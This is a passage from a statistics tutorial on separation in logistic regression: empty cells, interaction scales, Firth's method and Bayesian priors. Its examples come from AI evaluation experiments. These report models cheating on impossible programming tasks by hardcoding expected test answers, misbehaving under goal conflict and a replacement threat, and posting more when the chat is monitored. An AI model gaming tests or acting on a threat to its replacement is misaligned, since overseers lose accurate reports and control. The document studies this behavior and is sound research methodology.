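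Experiments that compare several AI models can easily have this problem. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in none of Ozer and Nti's 120 programming tasks, so all six of its cells were empty. A regression that allowed the effect of pressure to differ between AI models could not determine the effect on Claude Opus 5.5, even though 120 runs without cheating are fairly good evidence that it rarely cheats under any of the conditions.

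### Changing the reference cell

Researchers can choose which cell the intercept describes. If they use the combined cell in the running example, the intercept is −0.41. The coefficient for removing goal conflict is −2.04, the coefficient for removing the threat is −1.79, and only the interaction is infinite. The fitted rates are still 0%, 10%, 8% and 40%, because the choice of cell changes only which comparisons the coefficients describe.

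This coding is usually more informative when the baseline is empty. Both simple effects compare cells that contain events, so their standard errors and Wald tests are usable. Reversing the sign of the first simple effect gives the effect of adding goal conflict when the threat is present, an odds ratio of 7.7 (95% interval 2.4 to 25).

The interaction is infinite whichever cell is the reference. Recoding one factor reverses the interaction's sign, and recoding both leaves it unchanged. Coding each factor as −½ and +½, a common choice in experiments, makes all four coefficients infinite wherever the single empty cell lies, because each coefficient is then an average or a contrast that involves all four cells.

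Deleting the runs in an empty cell can change a regression's reference group without warning. When Sablica and colleagues removed the four respondents behind the separation, the coefficient for the highest knowledge level in one version of their regression went from −5.68 to +1.27, although the fitted values for the other 296 people stayed the same. The original comparison group was gone, so the new coefficient compared knowledge levels among people with the highest trust.

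### Testing the interaction

The likelihood-ratio test of the interaction still works for the running example because the additive model has finite estimates. The table compares the observed counts with the additive model's fitted counts.

| Cell | Observed misbehaviors | Fitted by the additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 0 | 0.52 |
| Goal conflict only | 5 | 4.48 |
| Replacement threat only | 4 | 3.48 |
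| Both factors | 20 | 20.52 |

The additive model's fitted counts differ from the observed counts by about half an event in each cell. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 1.22 with one degree of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.27, and the score test gives a p-value of 0.40. The interaction estimate is minus infinity, but there is almost no evidence that the interaction is negative. The profile interval runs from minus infinity to +1.48, so it includes zero and fairly large positive interactions.

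Given the results in the other cells, 50 baseline runs could never have produced significant evidence of a negative interaction, because the additive model predicted only half an event there and the count can't fall below zero. With 0 misbehaviors in 500 baseline runs and the other cells unchanged, the evidence would have been significant, with a statistic of 6.5 and a p-value of 0.01.

These p-values rely on a large-sample approximation, which is rough when the expected count in a cell is 0.52. This hardly matters for a p-value of 0.27, but a result near 0.05 would need an exact or simulated test.

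### The rarest cell sets the precision

If every cell contains some misbehavior and some good conduct, the variance of the estimated interaction is approximately

$$\sum_{\text{cells}}\left(\frac{1}{\text{events}} + \frac{1}{\text{non-events}}\right).$$

The interaction adds and subtracts four independent log-odds, so its variance is the sum of their variances. Each cell contributes $1/[n\,p(1-p)]$, as in the two-cell standard error given earlier. This equals one over the expected number of events plus one over the expected number of non-events.

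With one baseline event, the contributions are:

| Cell | Events / non-events | Contribution to the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 1 / 49 | 1.02 |
| Goal conflict only | 5 / 45 | 0.22 |
| Replacement threat only | 4 / 46 | 0.27 |
| Both factors | 20 / 30 | 0.08 |
| Total | | 1.60 |

The variance is 1.60, of which the baseline accounts for 64%, and the standard error is 1.26. The interaction estimate of +0.34 has a 95% interval from −2.1 to +2.8, so it is not much more informative than the estimate of minus infinity.

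Adding runs to the other three cells helps little. Doubling their runs, at the same rates, would take 150 more runs and lower the standard error only to 1.14. Doubling the baseline runs would take 50 more and lower it to 1.04. An equal split is inefficient when the baseline rate is expected to be low. The most efficient share of runs for each cell is proportional to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the cell's rate. If the baseline rate is 1% and the other rates are as observed, a standard error of 0.5 requires about 2,080 runs split equally, but about 1,460 if roughly half of them go to the baseline.

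### The interaction in percentage points

Rates have no infinite values, so an interaction on that scale is always finite. In the running example, it is

$$40 - 10 - 8 + 0 = +22 \text{ percentage points.}$$

Goal conflict raises the rate by 32 points with the threat and by 10 points without it. One baseline misbehavior would change the interaction from +22 to +24, so it would remain positive.

The usual standard error is the square root of the sum of $\hat p(1-\hat p)/n$ over the cells. It comes to 9.0 points, which gives an interval from 4.4 to 39.6. This is too small a standard error because the empty baseline cell adds zero to the sum, as in the earlier comparison of two cells.

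Newcombe's method, described earlier for the difference between two rates, extends to this case. Price and Bonett, in *A comparison of two varying coefficient meta-analysis methods*, credit the extension to Zou, Huang and Zhang (2009). It takes the Wilson limits $l$ and $u$ of each cell and combines the distances that would make the interaction smaller. The lower limit is

$$22 - \sqrt{(\hat p_{\text{both}} - l_{\text{both}})^2 + (u_{\text{goal}} - \hat p_{\text{goal}})^2 + (u_{\text{threat}} - \hat p_{\text{threat}})^2 + (\hat p_{\text{neither}} - l_{\text{neither}})^2}$$

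$$= 22 - \sqrt{12.4^2 + 11.4^2 + 10.8^2 + 0^2} = 2.0 \text{ points.}$$

The upper limit uses the opposite distances:

$$22 + \sqrt{13.8^2 + 5.7^2 + 4.8^2 + 7.1^2} = 39.2 \text{ points.}$$

The empty cell now contributes 7.1 points, but only to the upper limit, because a higher baseline rate would make the interaction larger. The lower limit drops from 4.4 to 2.0 because the Wilson intervals for the cells with 5 and 4 events extend further above the estimates than below them. Empty cells matter more when there are several. If only the combined cell had any misbehavior, still at 20 in 50, the usual interval would be 26.4 to 53.6 points and the Wilson-based one 24.0 to 55.6.

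*An Improved Confidence Interval for a Linear Function of Binomial Proportions* (Price and Bonett, 2004) offers a simpler fix. With four cells, it adds half a misbehavior and half a clean run to each cell before applying the usual formula. For the running example, the interval is 3.6 to 39.5 points. The R function *ci.2x2.prop.bs* calculates adjusted intervals of this kind for two-by-two designs.

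All these intervals exclude zero, whereas the test in log-odds gave a p-value of 0.27. The results are compatible because the two scales define "no interaction" differently. The additive logistic model has no interaction in log-odds, yet its fitted rates of 1.0%, 9.0%, 7.0% and 41.0% imply an interaction of about +26 percentage points. Two factors that each multiply low odds by a large number nearly always produce a positive interaction in percentage points. The estimate in log-odds is negative because the observed interaction of +22 points is slightly smaller than the additive logistic model predicts.

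A safety team that wants to know how many extra incidents the combination of factors would cause should use percentage points. Researchers who want to claim that the threat makes the model more sensitive to goal conflict, beyond raising its odds of misbehavior generally, need the log-odds interaction, and the running example can't show whether that interaction is positive or negative. The conclusion can differ even between two standard regression models. In the health survey, a likelihood-ratio test supported dropping the interaction from a logistic model but not from one with a complementary log-log scale, which also converts rates into an unlimited range. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see which cells are empty.

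## Firth's penalized likelihood

A likelihood-ratio test can show whether an effect exists when a cell is empty, but it gives no usable estimate of the effect's size. Firth's widely used method adds a term to the log-likelihood that keeps every coefficient finite. In the running example, it changes the interaction estimate from minus infinity to −0.56. That number depends on both the data and the added term, and when event rates are near zero, the added term can matter more.

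### The penalty

Ordinary logistic regression chooses the coefficients that maximize the log-likelihood. Firth's method maximizes

$$\tilde l(\beta) = l(\beta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left|X^\top W X\right|.$$

- $\beta$ is the list of all coefficients, including the intercept, and $l(\beta)$ is the ordinary log-likelihood.
- $X$ is a table with a row for each run and a column for each coefficient. $X^\top$ is the same table with rows and columns swapped.
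- $W$ is a square table with the number $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$ on its diagonal for each run $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Here $\pi_i$ is the probability of misbehavior that the regression predicts for that run.
- The vertical bars stand for the determinant, a single number calculated from a square table.

The product $X^\top W X$ is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the experiment could estimate the coefficients if the predicted probabilities were correct. A run contributes the most information when its predicted probability is one half and almost none when its outcome is nearly certain, so the added term favors moderate probabilities. Adding this term is equivalent to multiplying the likelihood by Jeffreys' prior, which for a single rate is the Beta(½, ½) prior described earlier. The estimate is the most probable set of coefficients under the posterior.

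Firth introduced the method in *Bias reduction of maximum likelihood estimates* (1993), mainly to reduce small-sample bias rather than to prevent infinite estimates. In small samples, maximum likelihood coefficients are on average too far from zero. Their bias is a sum of terms that shrink in proportion to $1/n$, $1/n^2$ and so on, where $n$ is the sample size. For a cell with a true rate of 10% and 50 runs, the first term is −0.09, so the estimated log-odds would average about −2.29 instead of −2.20. Firth removed the first term by changing the equations that define the estimate, which in logistic regression is the same as adding the penalty. The remaining bias is of order $n^{-2}$, according to the University of Warwick's page on Firth's own software. Doubling the sample therefore cuts it to about a quarter, while the ordinary bias would fall only by half.

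Heinze and Schemper applied the method to separated data in *A solution to the problem of separation in logistic regression* (2002). In their numerical studies, every Firth estimate was finite, even when the maximum likelihood estimate was not, and they conjectured that Firth estimates are finite for all data sets.

### Why the estimates are finite

Kosmidis and Firth proved the conjecture in 2020, assuming only that no column of $X$ is a linear combination of the others. They show in their first theorem that if any coefficient goes to infinity, the determinant goes to zero and its logarithm goes to minus infinity. The ordinary log-likelihood can never rise above zero, so the penalized log-likelihood must peak at finite values.

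The comparison of 0 out of 50 baseline runs with 5 out of 50 goal-conflict runs shows how the penalty keeps the estimate finite. When the goal-conflict coefficient rises from 4 to 10 and the goal-conflict rate stays at 10%, the log-likelihood rises by only 0.10. The penalty term falls by about 3.0, because the predicted baseline rate drops from 0.2% to 0.0005% and the baseline runs lose nearly all their information.

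The second theorem, on shrinkage, is Kosmidis and Firth's result that the penalized probabilities, taken together, are always closer to one half than the maximum likelihood ones. They measure closeness by the determinant, which is largest when every coefficient is zero and every predicted probability is therefore one half. The theorem applies only to the probabilities as a set, so although coefficients usually move toward zero as well, an individual one can move away from it.

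### Half an event in each cell

For the two-cell comparison, multiplying out $X^\top W X$ gives a simple determinant:

$$\left|X^\top W X\right| = 50\,p_0(1-p_0) \times 50\,p_1(1-p_1).$$

Taking half the logarithm and adding it to the log-likelihood is the same as multiplying the likelihood by the square root of this product. Apart from a constant, the penalized likelihood is

$$p_0^{0.5}(1-p_0)^{50.5} \times p_1^{5.5}(1-p_1)^{45.5}.$$

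The penalized likelihood is the ordinary likelihood for 0.5 misbehaviors and 50.5 clean runs in the baseline, and 5.5 misbehaviors and 45.5 clean runs with goal conflict. Firth's method adds half an event and half a non-event to every cell in this way whenever a regression has as many coefficients as cells, which is called a saturated model. The running example with an interaction has four coefficients for four cells, so a pocket calculator is enough to compute the estimates.

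| Cell | Events / non-events after the addition | Log-odds | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 0.5 / 50.5 | −4.62 | 1.0% |
| Goal conflict only | 5.5 / 45.5 | −2.11 | 10.8% |
| Replacement threat only | 4.5 / 46.5 | −2.34 | 8.8% |
| Both factors | 20.5 / 30.5 | −0.40 | 40.2% |

Relative to the baseline, goal conflict alone raises the estimated log-odds by 2.50 and the threat alone raises them by 2.28. The interaction is −0.40 + 2.11 + 2.34 − 4.62, or −0.56 before rounding. Its standard error, calculated from the fitted rates, is 1.61, so the Wald interval runs from −3.7 to 2.6. The baseline, which had no events, accounts for 79% of the interaction estimate's variance.

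One baseline misbehavior still changes the interaction's sign, though the jump is now only about 1.1.

| Misbehaviors in 50 baseline runs | Interaction, maximum likelihood | Interaction, Firth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | −0.56 |
| 1 | +0.34 | +0.55 |
| 2 | +1.06 | +1.09 |
| 3 | +1.48 | +1.44 |

In the row for one misbehavior, the coefficient moves away from zero. Adding half an event changes the baseline's log-odds more than the others', and a higher baseline makes the interaction larger. With three baseline events, the two methods nearly agree.

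For an empty cell, the estimate depends only on the number of runs. If the baseline had no events in 500 runs instead of 50, its log-odds would be −6.91 and the interaction −2.86. Comparing two empty cells with different numbers of runs therefore produces a spurious effect. With 0 misbehaviors in 60 runs of one condition and 0 in 120 runs of another, Firth's odds ratio is 0.50. The interval is very wide, but a reader who looks only at the estimate would conclude that the second condition halves the odds.

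If the regression has fewer coefficients than cells, the method adds different amounts to different cells. *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2016) describes the general rule. For each run $i$, the method adds $h_i/2$ of an event and $h_i/2$ of a non-event, where $h_i$ is the run's leverage, a measure of how strongly its outcome affects its own predicted probability. The leverages add up to the number of coefficients. The additive model for the running example has three, so the method adds 1.5 events and 1.5 non-events in total. The baseline gets only about 0.14 of each. The additive estimates were already finite, and they change little. The estimate for goal conflict goes from 2.23 to 2.12, and the estimate for the threat goes from 1.96 to 1.87.

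### Tests and intervals

Finite estimates come with finite standard errors, so the Wald test no longer breaks down completely. For the effect of goal conflict without the threat, the estimate is 2.50 and the standard error is 1.51. Their ratio is 1.66, which gives a p-value of 0.10.

The penalized likelihood-ratio test gives a different answer. It compares the highest penalized log-likelihood with the highest one possible when the coefficient is zero, and doubles the gap, as in the manual for the R package logistf on CRAN. Leaving out constants, these values are −20.25 and −22.82, so the statistic is 5.1 and the p-value 0.02. (The analyst must fix the coefficient at zero but keep its column in $X$. Deleting the column would change the penalty, and the two values would no longer be comparable.)

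The tests disagree because the penalized log-likelihood is asymmetric around the estimate. Effects of 0 and 5.0 are both 2.5 from the estimate, but 0 fits much worse, with a statistic of 5.1 compared with 1.5. The Wald test assumes a symmetric curve and gives both a statistic of 2.8, so it makes zero look more plausible than it is and very large effects look less plausible than they are.

Heinze and Schemper found that penalized likelihood-ratio tests and profile intervals are often preferable to the Wald versions. *Firth correction*, a page from Heinze's university, the Medical University of Vienna, gives this asymmetry as the reason. The profile intervals in the table come from the penalized likelihood-ratio test.

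| Coefficient | Estimate | Wald interval | Profile interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal conflict | 2.50 | −0.45 to 5.45 | 0.28 to 7.39 |
| Interaction | −0.56 | −3.7 to 2.6 | −5.5 to 2.0 |

The choice between the penalized test and the Wald test makes no practical difference for the interaction, since both intervals include large effects in either direction and the penalized test gives a p-value of 0.71. The choice matters a lot for the main comparison. With 50 runs per cell and no events in the baseline, the penalized test reaches the 5% level once the other cell has 4 events (p = 0.0499), while the Wald test after Firth's method reaches it only at 8.

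The penalized test gains this extra sensitivity without producing too many false positives. With 50 runs per cell and a true rate of 4% in both, a calculation over every possible pair of counts gives a false-positive rate of about 4% for the penalized test and 9% for the ordinary likelihood-ratio test. The rates differ mainly because only the ordinary test counts 0 against 3 events as significant.

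Profile intervals can still fail badly when the true effect is very large. Kosmidis and Firth point out that an experiment of fixed size has finitely many possible outcomes, so it can produce only finitely many intervals, all with finite limits. A large enough true effect therefore lies outside every one of them, whatever the confidence level. This applies to both Wald and profile intervals.

Such an effect can arise from plausible rates. Suppose that the true rate is 10% with goal conflict and one in 100,000 without it. The true coefficient is then 9.3, and the baseline will have no events in 99.95% of 50-run experiments. With 5 events in the other cell, Firth's profile interval ends at 7.39. Its upper limit would reach 9.3 only if that cell had more than 20 events, which practically never happens at a rate of 10%. The ordinary profile interval for the same counts has no upper limit, which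 represents the evidence better, because the limit of 7.39 comes from the penalty. A researcher should not cite that limit as evidence that the effect is no larger. The lower limit of 0.28 is more informative and is close to the score test's 0.33.

### Predicted rates near the floor

Shrinkage toward one half pulls low predicted rates upward. In ordinary logistic regression with an intercept, the average predicted rate always equals the observed event rate, but Firth's method doesn't guarantee this. In the running example, its average predicted rate is 31/204, or 15.2%, although the model misbehaved in 14.5% of runs. *Performance of Firth-and logF-type penalized methods in risk prediction* attributes this bias to the penalty on the intercept, the term that controls the average prediction.

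The relative error grows as events become rarer and the model has more coefficients. Puhr and colleagues simulated 45 kinds of data set with ten predictors and event rates from 1% to 10%. In the worst case, with 500 observations, an event rate of 5% and predictors that had no effect, Firth's method overestimated the event rate by 19.4%. Puhr and colleagues propose two corrections.

Firth-type logistic regression with intercept correction (FLIC) keeps all of Firth's coefficients except the intercept, so the odds ratios stay the same. It refits the intercept by maximum likelihood so that the average predicted rate equals the observed rate.

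FLAC, the version with an added covariate, treats the fractional events and non-events as extra data. It combines them with the real observations, adds a variable that marks the extra data, and fits an ordinary logistic regression. The added variable accounts for the artificially high event rate in the extra data. FLAC also makes the average predicted probability equal the observed event rate, but it changes the other coefficients slightly.

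Puhr and colleagues illustrate both with 5 events among 100 people without a risk factor and 1 event among 5 people with it. The table gives the predicted rates for that example and the running example.

| Group | Observed | Firth | FLIC | FLAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk factor | 5% | 5.4% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Risk factor | 20% | 25% | 22.8% | 16.8% |
| Neither factor | 0% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
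| Goal conflict only | 10% | 10.8% | 10.2% | 9.9% |
| Replacement threat only | 8% | 8.8% | 8.3% | 8.0% |
| Both factors | 40% | 40.2% | 38.6% | 39.2% |

In the simulations, the corrections also made individual predictions more accurate. FLIC lowered the typical error by up to 16% compared with Firth's method, and FLAC by up to 23%. In a study of 440 heart operations with 16 complications, Firth's method overestimated the complication rate by 15%. However, the odds ratio for the older surgical technique was 5.4, close to the maximum likelihood value of 5.7, and the conclusion about the technique did not change.

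These simulations are weaker evidence about experiments with empty cells, because separation occurred in at most 4 of 1,000 data sets per scenario and Puhr and colleagues excluded those. In the running example, the corrections correct the average across all cells but leave the empty baseline at 0.8% or 0.9%. That figure mostly reflects the half event that the penalty adds, and so would any estimate of incidents after release based on that figure. The exact upper bound of 5.8% better summarizes what 50 clean runs show.

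Some researchers use Firth's method only when they need it. *Evaluating variable selection methods for multivariable regression models*, a 2024 protocol for a simulation study, fits ordinary logistic regression by default and switches to Firth's method with FLIC if the data are separated. This keeps the usual estimates when the data aren't separated, but it makes results less comparable when a difference of one event changes the method. In the running example, the interaction would be +0.34 from maximum likelihood with one baseline event and −0.56 from Firth's method with none. A researcher who expects rates near zero could avoid this by planning to use Firth's method whatever the counts.

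### Teammates who admit to cheating

Ozer and colleagues expected and planned for separation in their experiment, which tested whether AI agents cheat more after a teammate admits to cheating. Each of the 420 teams had three agents running the same AI model and a fourth member whose only message, if any, was scripted. There were ten teams for each combination of seven AI models, three kinds of teammate and two monitoring conditions, with 1,260 agents in all.

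Each agent got one of the impossible programming tasks from Ozer and Nti's study, with instructions that added pressure by mentioning three failed attempts. Once every agent had run its tests, the scripted teammate either wrote that it had hardcoded the expected answer, wrote that it had left the contradictory test failing and reported the problem, or stayed silent. The message about hardcoding also included the line "Everyone does it with these broken suites." Half the teams were told that a human auditor reviewed the chat.

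| AI model | Cheated, silent teammate | Cheated, honest teammate | Cheated, cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3% | 45.0% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78.3% | 73.3% | 90.0% |

Ozer and colleagues planned a regression with a separate coefficient for each AI model and each task. The two Claude models never cheated and GPT-5.6 Sol always did, so the coefficients for these models had no finite maximum likelihood estimates. Before collecting any data, the team had registered Firth's method with penalized likelihood-ratio tests as the fallback. They computed confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole teams of AI models, because teammates could read each other's messages.

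The table shows their results for cheating and three other outcomes, with simple odds ratios calculated from the counts for comparison. All p-values are one-sided, in the direction Ozer and colleagues predicted.

| Outcome and comparison | Rates | Simple odds ratio | Firth odds ratio (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating: cheating vs. silent teammate | 66.2% vs. 62.9% | 1.16 | 1.96 (1.08 to 4.46) | 0.004 |
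| Cheating: honest vs. silent teammate | 55.7% vs. 62.9% | 0.74 | 0.35 (0.17 to 0.60) | < 0.001 |
| Cheaters who called cheating normal: cheating vs. silent teammate | 13.7% vs. 3.4% | 4.49 | 4.37 (2.28 to 12.58) | < 0.001 |
| Posting about one's own task: monitored vs. unmonitored chat | 6.3% vs. 3.2% | 2.07 | 2.45 (1.42 to 5.42) | > 0.99 |
| Reporting the cheating teammate: monitored vs. unmonitored chat | 31.0% vs. 29.0% | 1.09 | 1.34 (0.57 to 3.42) | 0.053 |

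The first three results were significant after a correction for testing five hypotheses. Ozer and colleagues had predicted that monitoring would reduce posting, which the instructions forbade. Posting increased instead, so the p-value was near 1.

A cheating teammate raised the rate by 3.3 percentage points, yet the odds ratio is nearly 2. Ozer and colleagues explain that the regression compares agents of the same AI model, so models that always or never cheat contribute nothing to the estimate. The odds ratio therefore describes only the models whose behavior could change, while the difference in rates averages over all seven. Both figures are useful, but the odds ratio alone would suggest a much larger effect across the seven models than occurred.

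Even among the models that could change, 1.96 is an average of very different responses. The simple odds ratio for a cheating teammate is about 16 for DeepSeek, 2.5 for Qwen, and 0.66 for Kimi, which changed in the opposite direction. The overall result therefore depends heavily on DeepSeek.

Firth's method would also produce a separate teammate effect for each Claude model, but the estimate would be meaningless. With 0 out of 60 in both conditions, adding half an event to each gives an odds ratio of 1, with a Wald interval from about 0.02 to 53. Over 90% of these models' agents read the teammate's post and none of the 360 Claude agents in the experiment cheated, which is better evidence that the models resisted the message.

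The p-value of 0.004 probably overstates the evidence for the first result, because the penalized test treats the three agents in a team as independent. The interval allows for their influence on each other, and one end of it is close to 1.

### A coefficient of −10.1

The second experiment had the opposite problem, because in some cells a model made the same choice every time. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave models a choice between a safe option and a gamble. One wording described what would be saved, for instance 200 of 600 people for certain, and the other described the same outcome as a loss, with 400 people certain to die. Seven cards held further information about the options, and the model could read some of them before deciding, up to a limit of zero, two, three or four.

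Six models made 11,519 choices in four scenarios, including paraphrases and versions with the wording reversed. Without cards, every model chose the safe option less often under loss wording, by 27 to 79 percentage points when each scenario had equal weight in both wordings. The gap was mostly smaller with cards, but Chandramouli and Gernand caution that the prompt format also changed and that most cards gave reasons to prefer the safe option.

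For each model, the study fitted a logistic regression with Firth's method to about 1,920 choices, adjusting for scenario and version. Loss wording had a statistically significant effect at every card limit in every model, except in Qwen3 235B at the two-card limit. The table compares some of the loss-wording coefficients with the gaps in the same data.

| Model and card limit | Gap in safe choices, percentage points | Coefficient for loss wording (95% Wald interval) |
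|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no cards | 59 | −10.1 (−13.2 to −7.0) |
| Llama 4 Maverick, no cards | 88 | −5.6 (−6.4 to −4.8) |
| GPT-4o-mini, no cards | 67 | −4.1 (−4.7 to −3.5) |
| GPT-4o-mini, 4 cards | 58 | −7.1 (−9.8 to −4.3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no cards | 30 | −2.1 (−2.7 to −1.5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 4 cards | 8 | −2.1 (−3.4 to −0.7) |

Taken literally, a coefficient of −10.1 means that loss wording divides the odds of a safe choice by about 24,000. But Llama 4 Maverick had a much larger gap and a coefficient about half as large. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap shrank from no cards to four cards while the coefficient grew. Chandramouli and Gernand attribute the largest coefficients to cells in which every choice under gain wording was safe, and they advise readers to "compare signs and intervals rather than sizes."

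The results for the original wordings show that the data only loosely determine the size of the coefficient. Without cards, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in all 120 gain-worded runs and in 46 of 120 loss-worded runs. Adding half a choice of each kind to the counts for each wording gives a coefficient of −6.0. The regression, which also uses the paraphrases and adjusts for scenario and version, gives −10.1. Both estimates support the conclusion that loss wording made safe choices much rarer, but neither reliably measures the size of the effect.

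The advice to compare intervals also needs some care, because these are Wald intervals. As in the running example, the end farther from zero depends largely on the penalty. The nearer end is usually conservative when a cell is full or empty, so the finding that an effect exists probably holds.

To study the change from two to four allowed cards, Chandramouli and Gernand fitted a separate regression to only the loss-worded runs. This excluded the cells where models nearly always chose the safe option. The odds ratios from this regression are much easier to interpret. Allowing one more card multiplied the odds of a safe choice by 1.91 for GPT-4.1 (95% interval 1.10 to 3.34) and by 0.55 for GPT-4o-mini (0.45 to 0.67).

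## Weakly informative Bayesian priors

In a Bayesian regression, the researcher chooses a prior for each coefficient and can base it on knowledge of the subject, whereas Firth's method derives its penalty from a formula. A weakly informative prior makes absurd effects unlikely, such as an odds ratio in the billions, but allows a wide range of others. It also produces finite intervals when a cell is empty, although the prior then determines one end of the interval almost entirely.

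### One limit from the data and one from the prior

Take the baseline with 0 misbehaviors in 50 runs and the goal-conflict cell with 5 in 50. To leave only one unknown, hold the goal-conflict rate at its observed 10%, which is odds of 1/9. If the goal-conflict coefficient is $\beta$, the baseline odds are $e^{-\beta}/9$, and the probability of an empty baseline is

$$\left(1 + \frac{e^{-\beta}}{9}\right)^{-50}.$$

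As shown earlier, this probability rises from 0.5% at $\beta = 0$ to 90% at 4, then levels off just below 100%. The data are therefore 175 times as likely under a coefficient of 4 as under 0, but almost equally likely under 6 and 12. With a normal prior centered on zero with a standard deviation of 2.5, a coefficient of 6 ends up about 5,600 times as plausible as 12. With a Cauchy prior of scale 2.5, which has a similar center but much heavier tails, 6 ends up only 3.5 times as plausible as 12.

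The table shows the posterior for $\beta$ under five priors, all centered on zero. (The log-F prior is explained below.)

| Prior for the coefficient | Posterior median | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, scale 1 | 1.4 | 0.3 to 2.9 |
| Normal, scale 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.9 to 6.4 |
| log-F(1,1) | 3.3 | 0.9 to 9.5 |
| Normal, scale 5 | 4.8 | 1.3 to 12 |
| Cauchy, scale 2.5 | 5.2 | 1.1 to 112 |

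All five lower limits are above zero, and they differ by only 1.0. The upper limits range from 2.9 (an odds ratio of 18) to 112 (an odds ratio with 49 digits). Rainey (2016) proves in *Technical Appendix for "Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models"* that, in general, the posterior is proportional to the prior far out in the direction of separation.

The methods can disagree in this way and still give similar point estimates. If the intercept has no prior and the goal-conflict rate is free to vary, the most probable coefficient is 2.47 with the log-F prior, 2.52 with the normal prior of scale 2.5 and 2.53 with the Cauchy prior. Firth's estimate is 2.50. A researcher who compared only these estimates would wrongly conclude that the choice of method doesn't matter.

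The usual shortcut of adding and subtracting two standard errors relies on a normal approximation, which can miss plausible values. In Rainey's simulated example with one empty group, the approximation missed much larger coefficients that were plausible under the full posterior. Researchers should therefore take the interval from the posterior itself, which software usually approximates by drawing thousands of random values from it.

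### Three families of default priors

*A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues, 2008) proposes a Cauchy prior with scale 2.5 for each coefficient except the intercept. The proposal is based on the observation that very large effects are rare. A change of 5 in log-odds moves a rate from about 1% to 50%, or from 50% to 99%, and few real factors have effects that large. To make the scale comparable across predictors, the method first shifts each yes-or-no predictor to an average of zero, keeping its two values one unit apart, and rescales other predictors to a standard deviation of 0.5.

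The intercept gets a Cauchy prior with scale 10. A scale of 2.5 would imply that the rate in an average case is probably between 1% and 99%, which might not make sense for something like a rare disease.

Gelman and colleagues show the prior's effect on a survey of the 1964 US presidential election. No Black respondent supported the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, so the maximum likelihood coefficient for race was minus infinity. The prior gave a stable estimate for 1964 and hardly changed the estimates for other elections. In a regression on data from HIV patients, the prior changed a separated coefficient from −20.99, with a standard error of 889, to −6.74, with a standard error of 1.22.

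The Cauchy prior is weaker than this reasoning suggests, since it puts 30% probability on coefficients beyond ±5 and 16% on those beyond ±10. Gelman (2014) later wrote that it "really is too weak in general" and reported moving toward stronger priors.

Normal priors are the simplest alternative. The R package rstanarm uses them by default, with a scale of 2.5 divided by the predictor's standard deviation. For a factor that is on in half the runs, the scale is 5. The R package brms gives coefficients a flat prior unless the user sets another. Under separation, neither the data nor a flat prior limits the size of the coefficient, so the posterior can't be normalized and has no valid interval.

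Greenland and Mansournia (2015), in *Penalization, bias reduction, and default priors*, prefer the log-F family, whose density is proportional to

$$\frac{e^{m\beta/2}}{(1+e^{\beta})^{m}}.$$

They recommend $m = 1$, which puts 95% of the prior probability on odds ratios between 1/648 and 648. With $m = 2$, the range narrows to between 1/39 and 39.

The formula is also the likelihood of $m/2$ events and $m/2$ non-events in a group whose log-odds equal $\beta$, so a researcher can enter the prior as data. For the goal-conflict coefficient with $m = 1$, the researcher adds two records, one event and one non-event, each with weight 1/2. Both records have goal conflict set to 1 and every other predictor, including the intercept's column of ones, set to 0. Any logistic regression program that accepts fractional weights will then find the most probable coefficients. *Approximate Bayesian logistic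 regression via penalized likelihood estimation with data augmentation* (Discacciati, 2014) presents a Stata command, penlogit, that adds such records automatically.

Greenland and Mansournia suggest a prior with a different center, or more conveniently no prior, for intercepts and for coefficients that could reasonably be extreme. Without a prior on the intercept, the average fitted rate equals the observed rate, which Firth's method doesn't guarantee. Gelman is reluctant to leave out the prior because some subsets of data contain only successes or only failures. This concern applies to misbehavior experiments, where an intercept may be estimated only from runs without misbehavior.

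### When Firth's method points the wrong way

According to *Separation and rare events*, Firth's method can give an estimate in the opposite direction from the separation when the data set is large and both the outcome and the predictor are rare.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 5,000 ordinary runs and in 0 of 50 runs of a new scenario. Firth's method adds half an event to each group, which hardly changes the large group's rate but raises the small group's to about 1%. The estimated odds of misbehavior are then 4.7 times as high in the new scenario, even though none occurred there. A log-F(1,1) prior on the scenario coefficient, with no prior on the intercept, gives an odds ratio of 0.74, because a prior centered on zero pulls the estimate toward no effect but not past it.

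### Posterior means that do not exist

The Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that it has no mean, so the running average of random draws from it never converges. Ghosh, Li and Mitra (2015), in *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression*, prove that when the coefficients have independent Cauchy priors, a coefficient has no posterior mean exactly when its predictor is a "solitary separator." This is a predictor that is zero or positive for every event and zero or negative for every non-event, or the reverse.

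Whether a factor is a solitary separator depends on its coding. If goal conflict is coded 1 when present and 0 when absent, the runs with value 1 include both events and non-events, so the factor isn't a solitary separator. If the coding is reversed, only the baseline runs, which have no events, have the value 1, and the factor is a solitary separator. The reversed coding is still attractive because it keeps the maximum likelihood intercept finite. Coding the factor as −½ and +½, consistent with the centering that Gelman and colleagues recommend, restores the posterior mean.

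Software will report a posterior mean even when none exists, because the average of any finite number of draws is finite. Ghosh and colleagues drew a million values for a simulated data set with a solitary separator, and the running average still diverged. The posterior median and credible interval always exist, although the interval can be as wide as the one in the last row of the table above.

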